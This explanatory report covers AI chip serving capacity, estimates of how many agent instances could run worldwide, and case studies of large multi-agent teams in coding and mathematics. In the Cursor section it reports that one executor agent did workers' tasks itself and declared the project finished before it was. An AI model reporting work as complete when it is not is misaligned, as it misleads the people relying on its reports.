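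Speculative decoding could multiply the speeds in the first column by up to three. At triple speed, 2,600 sessions would each run at about 36 tokens per second, just above the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable, though checking the guessed tokens against such long contexts would take a lot of computing. A rack can also have more sessions open than it could serve if they all generated text at once, because sessions paused for a tool need memory but no bandwidth.

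Nexithon Technologies reports two MLPerf Endpoints results that show the same trade-off on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after GB300. Each request got 161 tokens per second when the machine handled five at a time, and 32 when it handled 1,536. The larger batch produced 61 times as many tokens per second in total, so each token in the smaller batch used about 61 times as much machine time.

The slow requests also took much longer to start. A tenth of them waited more than nine seconds for a first token, compared with a fifth of a second for the fast ones. Nexithon Technologies recommends judging a system by its "goodput", the number of requests per second that meet every target for speed and waiting time. As an operator adds requests, goodput peaks and then falls, even while total token output is still rising.

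Operators can shift this balance by running prefill and decode on the same chips, as in chunked prefill, or on separate groups of chips. According to a November 2026 paper on the TaiChi serving system, cited by Nexithon Technologies, sharing chips works better when users need the first token quickly, and separating them works better when users need the later tokens to stream quickly. TaiChi combines the two approaches and raised goodput by up to 40 percent.

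The measured number of agents per chip varies widely, even on the same hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in Artificial Analysis's benchmark, GB300 chips served 57.5 agents each and the older H200 chips served 1.4. The benchmark counts only the agents that a system can sustain at a set speed. At the GB300 rate, a rack of 72 chips would serve about 4,100 agents. But in an MLPerf Endpoints result that NVIDIA cites and MLCommons has verified, 48 GB300 chips served only 48 requests at a time, each at 56 tokens per second.

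The second test used Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and its contexts were probably longer. The difference seems more likely to come from the required speed, and perhaps from software that suited the model poorly, than from a lack of memory. At half a byte each, K3's weights would take 1.4 of the 13.8 terabytes on those 48 chips, leaving more than 250 gigabytes for each request. Neither result is the general capacity of a GB300 rack, and a count of agents per chip is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the context length and the speed.

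### Why capacity has grown faster than computing speed

If memory and bandwidth often set the limit, operations per second are a poor measure of how many instances a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads the index covers, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

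A group of eight H100s, a common size for that chip, has 640 gigabytes of HBM. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the remaining 140 hold 28 sessions of 142,000 tokens, or 3.5 per chip. A GB300 rack holds about 56 per chip, 16 times as many, partly because each chip has more memory and partly because 72 chips, rather than eight, share one copy of the weights.

Group size affects capacity. The index gives GB300 chips in a rack of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of B300 chips in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon. Seventy-two chips in groups of eight have to store nine copies of the weights, one per group, and read all nine at every step.

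Li found in November 2026 that capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Multiplying last year's number of agents by the growth in computing capacity would therefore miss more than 40 percent of this year's capacity to serve them. In May, Epoch AI had expected capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs, and computing to be the slower-growing limit in the long run. That forecast assumed that chips would process every input from scratch, which makes computing more important than it is for agents.

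Nvidia's claims for its next generation are even larger. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on AgentX. Nvidia made the measurements itself and published them while SemiAnalysis's review was pending. Nvidia specifies elsewhere that the 30-fold figure is for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. The older system can serve very few users at such speeds, so the ratio would be large even if the new one served only a modest number.

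The advantage shrinks at a less demanding speed. In the MLPerf Endpoints results for Kimi K3, 32 Rubin chips served 1,024 requests at 50 tokens per second each. Nvidia compares this with the 48 requests on 48 GB300 chips, a 32-fold increase in requests per chip. But each Rubin chip used about two and a half times as much power, and throughput per kilowatt rose about 11-fold. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result when Nvidia published the comparison, and if the GB300 system was poorly tuned for K3, part of this smaller gain comes from a weak baseline.

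## How many instances could the world's AI chips run?

One rack of 72 chips can serve a few hundred instances or more than ten thousand, depending on the model, the context length and the speed of each instance. Estimates for a company or the whole world combine such figures with a stock of chips, and range from about 100,000 to 1.9 billion instances. Most of that range comes from counting different things on different hardware.

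### OpenAI's tokens, converted into workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers for OpenAI starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 handled in a day. OpenAI doesn't publish that number, so Epoch AI estimated it from both hardware and usage.

OpenAI seemed to have chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s, and to use 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. Chips doing this work reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, so OpenAI's could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could therefore process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

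The usage-based estimate starts with ChatGPT, which was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed that software connected directly to the model added a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. This is at least plausible, since Google's models were reportedly processing about 35 trillion a day. The two approaches together gave the median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI converted that into 80 million workers using human thinking speed, and into 2.4 to 24 million using METR's software tasks.

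Epoch AI's median of 7 million is near the middle of the task-based range. The 90 percent interval, from 400,000 to about 300 million, is far wider than the uncertainty about OpenAI's chips because it also includes uncertainty about how many model tokens replace one token of human thought. The estimate includes only chips already running models for users. If OpenAI had stopped all training and research, the same method would give about 16 million.

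### The brain as a yardstick

The older method assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day equal those of about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI's own median estimate is about 70 times higher.

The gap comes mostly from the number of operations per token. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 8.3 tokens per second, a brain running at 10^15 operations per second uses about 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion, which is 200 to 1,200 times fewer. The brain method's figure is also for brains that work around the clock, and with eight-hour days it would be about 350,000 workers.

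Nobody knows the brain's speed in operations per second to within a factor of ten. Karnofsky's 2022 essay used 10^14, which would raise the count for OpenAI's chips to more than a million. A deeper problem is that a program may need a very different number of operations than a brain does for the same job. The brain-based figure deserves little weight now that people can count the tokens a model uses on a task, though it was a reasonable guess when there were no capable models to measure.

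### Counting from memory shipments

A year later, Li and Bye estimated how many agents all the world's new chips could run. They started from high-bandwidth memory because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, measured by value, and over 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors.

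Li and Bye projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300 chips that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. This gives 33 to 171 million concurrent agents with today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. Epoch AI describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

These results probably correspond to about 33 million chips. If Li and Bye used the 57.5 agents per GB300 that Artificial Analysis measured with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 33 million chips would run 1.9 billion agents. On that assumption, each chip runs only one to five agents with a frontier model. Developers of closed models don't publish how many sessions a chip serves, which may be why Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among the inputs, alongside memory supply and serving benchmarks.

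Thirty-three million GB300s would also need tens of gigawatts of electricity. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that the same benchmark found 61,400 agents per megawatt, at which rate 1.9 billion agents would need 31 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figure of about 1.9 kilowatts of server power per GB300 gives 64 gigawatts. By comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

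These estimates assume that every chip runs agents, with none used for training, recommendation systems or image generators. They also assume that the models stay the same. A more efficient frontier model in 2027 would raise the range, and a larger one would lower it.

### A million fast copies at one company

AI 2027, a forecast from April 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 one leading company could be running about a million copies of its AI agents for its own research. Each would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, and together they would use 6 percent of the company's computing capacity.

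The company uses 10,000 hypothetical chips of its own design for its AI researchers. Each chip is far larger than today's, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second, which is not much more than a whole GB200 rack has.

For early 2027, the forecast considers a model of 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 chips. The weights take up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory, which leaves 11 terabytes for the caches of 440 sessions with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip has to read all 16 terabytes to generate one token for each session, which limits each session to 45 tokens per second. At that speed, the 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies. The company could also split the weights across groups of ten chips and serve only ten sessions per group, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

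The forecast's figures fall between these extremes. For the first quarter of 2027, it has 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. By the fourth quarter the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, and the forecast's detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The figure of a million copies comes from the forecast's summary, which gives a speed of 500 words, or about 650 tokens, per second. Total output in the summary is therefore about 2.5 times that in the table. Part of the difference may be timing, since the table averages over the quarter and the summary describes the end of the year.

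Some of the inputs can now be checked. The unit for counting chips is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines by peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

| | Forecast of April 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
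| Yearly growth of the world stock | 2.25-fold | about 3.3-fold since 2022 |
| Leading company's stock in 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI grew from 0.38 to 1.74 million |
| Leading company's share of the world stock | about 9 percent in late 2025 | OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025 |
| Its spending on compute in 2026 | $30 to 40 billion | OpenAI planned $50 billion |
| Its power capacity, end of 2027 | about 10 gigawatts | OpenAI expects a low double-digit number |
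| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 operations | most Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26 |

The forecast was fairly accurate on chips and, if anything, a little low. Its 3.3-fold annual growth rate comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and covers the whole stock. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 135 million a year later, compared with 40 and 100 million in the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, as much as the forecast gives for world production in all of 2023.

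The forecast was much less accurate about training runs. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that runs were at least 40 times smaller than the forecast predicted for early 2026, though the disclosure covers only one company. The forecast derived the size of its 10-trillion-parameter model from the size of the training run, so smaller runs would imply a smaller model. Smaller models need less memory and less computing per token, so the same chips could run more copies than the forecast assumed.

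Running a million copies at 650 tokens per second on a million H100-equivalents requires 650 tokens per second from each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's rack figures work out to about 690 for Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 25,000 tokens. So today's hardware can already produce the total output with a model of Kimi's size, but it can't run each copy at 650 tokens per second. The 5 milliseconds of overhead at each step would limit a session on a GB200 rack to 200 tokens per second, or perhaps 600 with speculative decoding, even if reading weights and caches took no time.

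The rest of the forecast assumes that AI takes over AI research during 2027 and that the copies are superintelligent by the end of the year. Its accuracy about the number of AI chips is not evidence that this will happen.

### Which differences are real disagreements

| Estimate | Unit | Chips | Date | Model | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's operations ÷ a brain's | workers | 480,000 H100-equivalents | October 2025 | none in particular | 100,000 |
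| OpenAI's tokens, both conversions combined | workers | the same | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| AI researchers at one company | sessions at 500 words per second | 1 million H100-equivalents | end of 2027 | a future superintelligence | 1 million |
| Memory shipments, frontier models | sessions | AI chips from three years of memory shipments | end of 2027 | the most capable of 2026 | 33 to 171 million |
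| Memory shipments, cheap model | sessions | the same | end of 2027 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion |

The estimates of 7 million and 1.9 billion mostly agree once they are adjusted for the number of chips and the hours worked. If the chips made through 2027 have a capacity of 100 million H100s, that is about 200 times what OpenAI was using to run models in October 2025. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI by 200 gives 1.4 billion workers, with an interval from 80 million to 60 billion. Li and Bye's frontier agents, running nonstop, would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which is well inside that interval. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would match about 8 billion full-time employees, which is also inside it.

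The frontier range and the 1.9 billion figure describe the same chips running different models. The 1.9 billion figure applies to work that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do. For work that only the best models can do, the number of instances is at least 11 times smaller.

Estimates of how much computing a unit of work takes differ widely. The brain method and the thinking-speed method start from the same 10^25 operations but give results almost 700-fold apart. The conversion based on METR's tasks gives between 1/33 and 1/3 of the thinking-speed figure. Resolving the disagreement requires measuring what models do per token across many kinds of work.

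AI 2027 also differs from Li and Bye on efficiency. AI 2027 estimates one very fast copy per H100-equivalent. If 33 million GB300s is the right figure, Li and Bye's estimate is 0.4 to 2 frontier agents per H100-equivalent, at today's model speeds. But Li and Bye deliberately assumed 2026 models, while AI 2027 expected models to shrink fivefold during 2027 without losing ability. They disagree about how fast algorithms improve, and a developer's serving costs in late 2027 would show which estimate was closer.

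### One developer's share

No company controls all of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the calculations for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) | its own figures for power capacity |
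| Anthropic | over 1 million | a rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | known data centres |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps slightly under 2 million | a guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta's total of 2.3 million, before installation delays |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count by converting the power added each year into chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each one needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips, very close to the power-based estimate.

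Anthropic's figure is less certain. It relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them by using Amazon's and Google's designs. Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million seems reasonable.

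A developer with 10 to 15 percent of the chips behind Li and Bye's frontier range could run 3 to 26 million agents if it used those chips for nothing else. If it used 44 percent of its chips to run models for users, as OpenAI did in October 2025, it could run 1.5 to 11 million, nearly all of them working for customers. If it used 6 percent for in-house research, as in AI 2027, it could run 200,000 to 1.5 million agents for that research. That range includes the million copies AI 2027 forecasts, though today's models would run far more slowly than those copies.

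These shares may grow. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15 to 20 percent of operating capacity. In its illustration, the two companies start at 20 percent and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their combined share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that, neither could grow much faster than chip production. Renting can shift capacity faster. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

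### What else needs the chips

A developer uses most of its chips for work other than running its own agents. AI 2027's best guess at the breakdown for a leading company shows how the competition for chips might develop.

| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
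| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure of 44 percent for OpenAI suggests that serving users took a larger share in 2025 than in the forecast. At Anthropic, research and training took most of the compute budget that year. Some of the chips that serve customers are also hard to reassign. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, on chips that might amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

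The uses also overlap. A developer generates synthetic data by running its models, so many of its instances are writing text for other models to learn from. In the forecast, a monitoring model that takes about a tenth as much compute to run checks roughly half of what the other instances read and write, so adding agents also increases the compute needed for monitoring.

AI 2027 forecasts that even in late 2027, when superhuman AI researchers are available, the company will use only 6 percent of its chips to run them and 35 percent to run their experiments. The researchers need chips to test their ideas, such as a better training method. Past some point, another thousand researchers would only lengthen the queue for experiments, so the company stops adding them long before it runs out of chips. The number of agents in the forecast therefore depends on how much research needs to be tested by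 experiment.

### Delays and demand

Chips that have been sold aren't necessarily running. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia's sale of a chip and the chip's first use. Installation has become faster: the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. When the stock triples every year, a lag of one quarter reduces the number of chips in operation by about 25 percent, and a lag of two quarters reduces it by about 40 percent. As a result, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation at that point.

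If the stock were still tripling at the end of 2027, the same lags would cut Li and Bye's frontier range to 25–130 million or 19–99 million agents. The delay could be longer because their count starts from memory shipments. Manufacturers still have to build that memory into chips and servers, which then need buildings with enough power. OpenAI's plan for a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027 would require adding about five times its total 2025 capacity in two years.

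So far, demand for computing has exceeded supply. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and in November Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 at $433 million, less than it spent in an average week of the third quarter of 2026.

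It's less clear that customers will pay for tens of millions of frontier agents. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 percent of the compute served paying customers at current prices, that share would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, $1 trillion would pay for 4 to 8 percent of the compute, and the rest would have to go to research or other uses, or sit idle.

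A reader of Li and Bye's article pointed out that current prices won't last. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter. Cheaper agents would let the same revenue pay for many more of them, and work that isn't worth paying for today might become worthwhile. Scarcity could also raise the number of instances. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push up the price of frontier models and move everyday users to smaller ones, and a chip can serve many more sessions of a small model than of a large one.

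## How do systems of many agents work, and how large have they been?

Today's chips could run millions of instances, but the teams that have worked on a single task are much smaller, ranging from about four agents to about 10,000 in the systems described here. In most, a lead agent divides the work. In others, the agents choose their own tasks from a shared list or code repository.

### One request, step by step

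Anthropic's research tool, which has a lead agent and three to five subagents, is of the first kind. Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes the six steps the tool takes to handle an example request for a list of companies working on AI agents.

1. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, so that the plan survives if the context grows too long.
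2. The lead writes a brief for each subagent, which includes advice on tools and sources.
3. The subagents search in parallel. After each search, a subagent judges the results, looks for gaps and writes its next query.
4. Each subagent sends back a list of the companies it found.
5. The lead combines the lists and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it starts more subagents.
6. A separate citation agent goes through the documents and the finished report to find the passages that support each claim.

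The lead's briefs were too vague at first. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. In response, Anthropic added rough team sizes to the lead's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

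Running subagents and searches in parallel cut the time for complex requests by up to 90 percent. But the lead agent waited for every subagent in a group to finish before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. The lead also couldn't redirect a subagent once it had started. Findings could lose detail on their way through the lead, so Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs, such as code, in files and send the lead only a reference.

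### How much of the gain came from more tokens?

A team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. This means the team's score was nearly double Opus 4's, but it doesn't show what share of the questions the team answered correctly.

The team probably used far more tokens too. In Anthropic's usage data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95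 percent.

These percentages come from a different test, so we can't use them to work out what share of the 90.2 percent came from tokens. To measure that share, Anthropic would need to give a single agent the same token budget as the team, and it reports no such run. The run would have been awkward to set up, because one agent's context window would have filled up long before it used that many tokens. Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems before reading the post, thought getting around this limit was their key benefit. A single agent could also get around it by summarizing its earlier work and continuing, or by making several fresh attempts and choosing the best answer.

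Anthropic's explanation suggests that most of the gain came from the extra tokens, and that the team of agents was a practical way to use them. A better model can also improve results, and upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget.

Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for work where they need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and noted that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. But within eight months, large teams of agents were writing software.

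### Sixteen agents and a shared code repository

Claude Code now offers a looser design called agent teams alongside ordinary subagents. Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that subagents can report only to the agent that started them. In an agent team, one session still leads, but its teammates can message one another and claim tasks from a shared list. The list shows which tasks depend on others, and a task becomes available once the tasks it depends on are finished.

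*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a February 2026 experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with no lead agent, wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracked changes to the code, accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and removed its claim. A new session then started with an empty context, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes left in earlier sessions.

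The agents worked for two weeks, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. However, the programs it produces run less efficiently than those produced by GCC, a standard compiler, with all optimizations turned off, and it needs GCC for one step on one type of processor. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

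Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the kernel and giving the new compiler only a random selection of files. The agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again.

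This episode is better evidence about teamwork than the finished compiler is. The model and the number of agents were the same before and after the change, so the difference in results very likely came from how the work was divided. The compiler shows that 16 agents can do a job of this size at a known cost, but not that they did it better or more cheaply than four would have, because Carlini didn't run the project with four. Teaching slides from UT Austin make a similar point, that the experiment proves capability but doesn't make 16 the default size for a coding team. Companies also choose which of their runs to publish, so published successes are weak evidence of how often such teams fail.

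More agents might not have helped much by the last stage, when new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. Earlier models had done worse on it. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler still couldn't compile any large piece of real software.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

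Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also began without a lead agent. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents used locks too, but each lock covered a single task, while Cursor's covered a file that every agent needed.

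Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected a change only if the file had changed in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

The next versions gave agents separate roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a planner that wrote a full plan, an executor that assigned the parts to workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. This worked better, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then merged most of the planning and supervision into one executor that ran continuously. With about ten jobs to do at once, it paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself, and reported the project finished before it was.

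In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Workers each take one task, complete it on their own copy of the code, and send a report to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with one another. Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

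With this system, Cursor's agents spent close to a week in January 2026 building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. They made 10 million tool calls and saved about 1,000 changes per hour at the peak. Cursor reports using trillions of tokens across its experiments but does not give the cost. The browser could load Wikipedia and CNN with JavaScript switched off, though a little slowly. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not replace Chrome with it today.

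The number of agents depends on whether one counts a single team or the whole project. Cursor writes of "hundreds" of agents running at once and "thousands" working together. Wilson Lin, who ran the project, told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that the number peaked at about 2,000, with about 300 on each large machine. Cursor had split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions, planners and machine. The 2,000 agents were therefore more like seven teams of 300 that shared a code repository.

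According to The Decoder, Cursor's other projects include a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and an Excel clone with 1.6 million. Line counts measure activity, and a later Cursor experiment shows that they can be misleading.

In mid-2026, Cursor gave its old and new systems the same task, models and amount of time. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the task, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor graded the results with millions of test queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system passed 73 to 85 percent of them, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11 to 77 percent. Every version of the new system went on to pass all of them.

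In the least successful run, the old system used the model Grok 4.5 and saved 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of them. Planners with no information about one another had built three separate SQL packages. Cursor paused the run before the end of the second hour. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, partly because it sends each conflict to a neutral agent and makes planners record their design decisions in shared documents.

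The choice of models affected the price much more than the quality. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 for the workers cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411.

This is stronger evidence than the browser, because only the system's design changed between runs. It shows that how a team is organized can matter a great deal even when the models stay the same. It doesn't show that a team does better than one agent, because although Cursor also gave the task to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 working alone, it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

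### An orchestrator that learns to delegate

Anthropic and Cursor improved their agent teams mostly by rewriting instructions and software. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, instead trained a model to delegate. Schmid explains in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that Kimi K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning when to split a task and what to hand to subagents. According to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, the training rewarded the model for starting subagents as well as for correct solutions. Without the reward for starting subagents, a model used to working alone might rarely have tried delegating.

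Training changes only the orchestrator, not the subagents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach whose players are "frozen". Because the subagents' skill stays the same, it is presumably easier to tell whether a result came from good delegation.

Kimi gives limits of 100 subagents and over 1,500 tool calls for K2.5, and Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* raises these to 300 subagents and over 4,000 calls. At those limits each subagent averages only about 13 to 15 calls, so the design suits broad searches better than long pieces of work. In one of Moonshot's examples, 20 subagents each continue the novel *The Three-Body Problem* in a different literary style. These subagents hardly need to coordinate, so 20 separate users could have got much the same result.

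These are product limits, and they don't show that 300 subagents have worked together usefully. The reported speedup is also much smaller than the number of subagents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* states that in large searches the method shortens the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

### A thousand agents on Fermat's Last Theorem

In the second half of 2026, the largest teams worked on mathematics. In August, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took about eleven days, starting on August 7.

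The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which ones are ready to prove. A researcher also directed the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a total of about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean.

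In a second experiment, published in November, 1 lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. Each agent had its own small virtual machine. Anthropic had earlier put 100 agents on one machine, but more than half of those runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. Cursor had a similar problem when hundreds of agents compiled code on the same disk. In both cases, the limit came from the ordinary computers on which agents use their tools, and counts of AI chips don't include these computers.

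The second team was about nine times as fast as the first and used a third as many output tokens. The larger team may explain only part of the speedup, because the model was also newer and Anthropic supplied 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, that the first team had already proved. The token counts also suggest a smaller role for team size, since the second team as a whole wrote only about three times as many tokens per second as the first, with at least ten times as many agents. Its thousand agents averaged about 19 tokens per second each. Many may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a proof, or for other agents to prove something they needed.

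### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The largest of these teams belonged to OpenAI. On September 8, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

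Work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent about three messages an hour. Most of what the agents wrote was therefore their own reasoning and calculations.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

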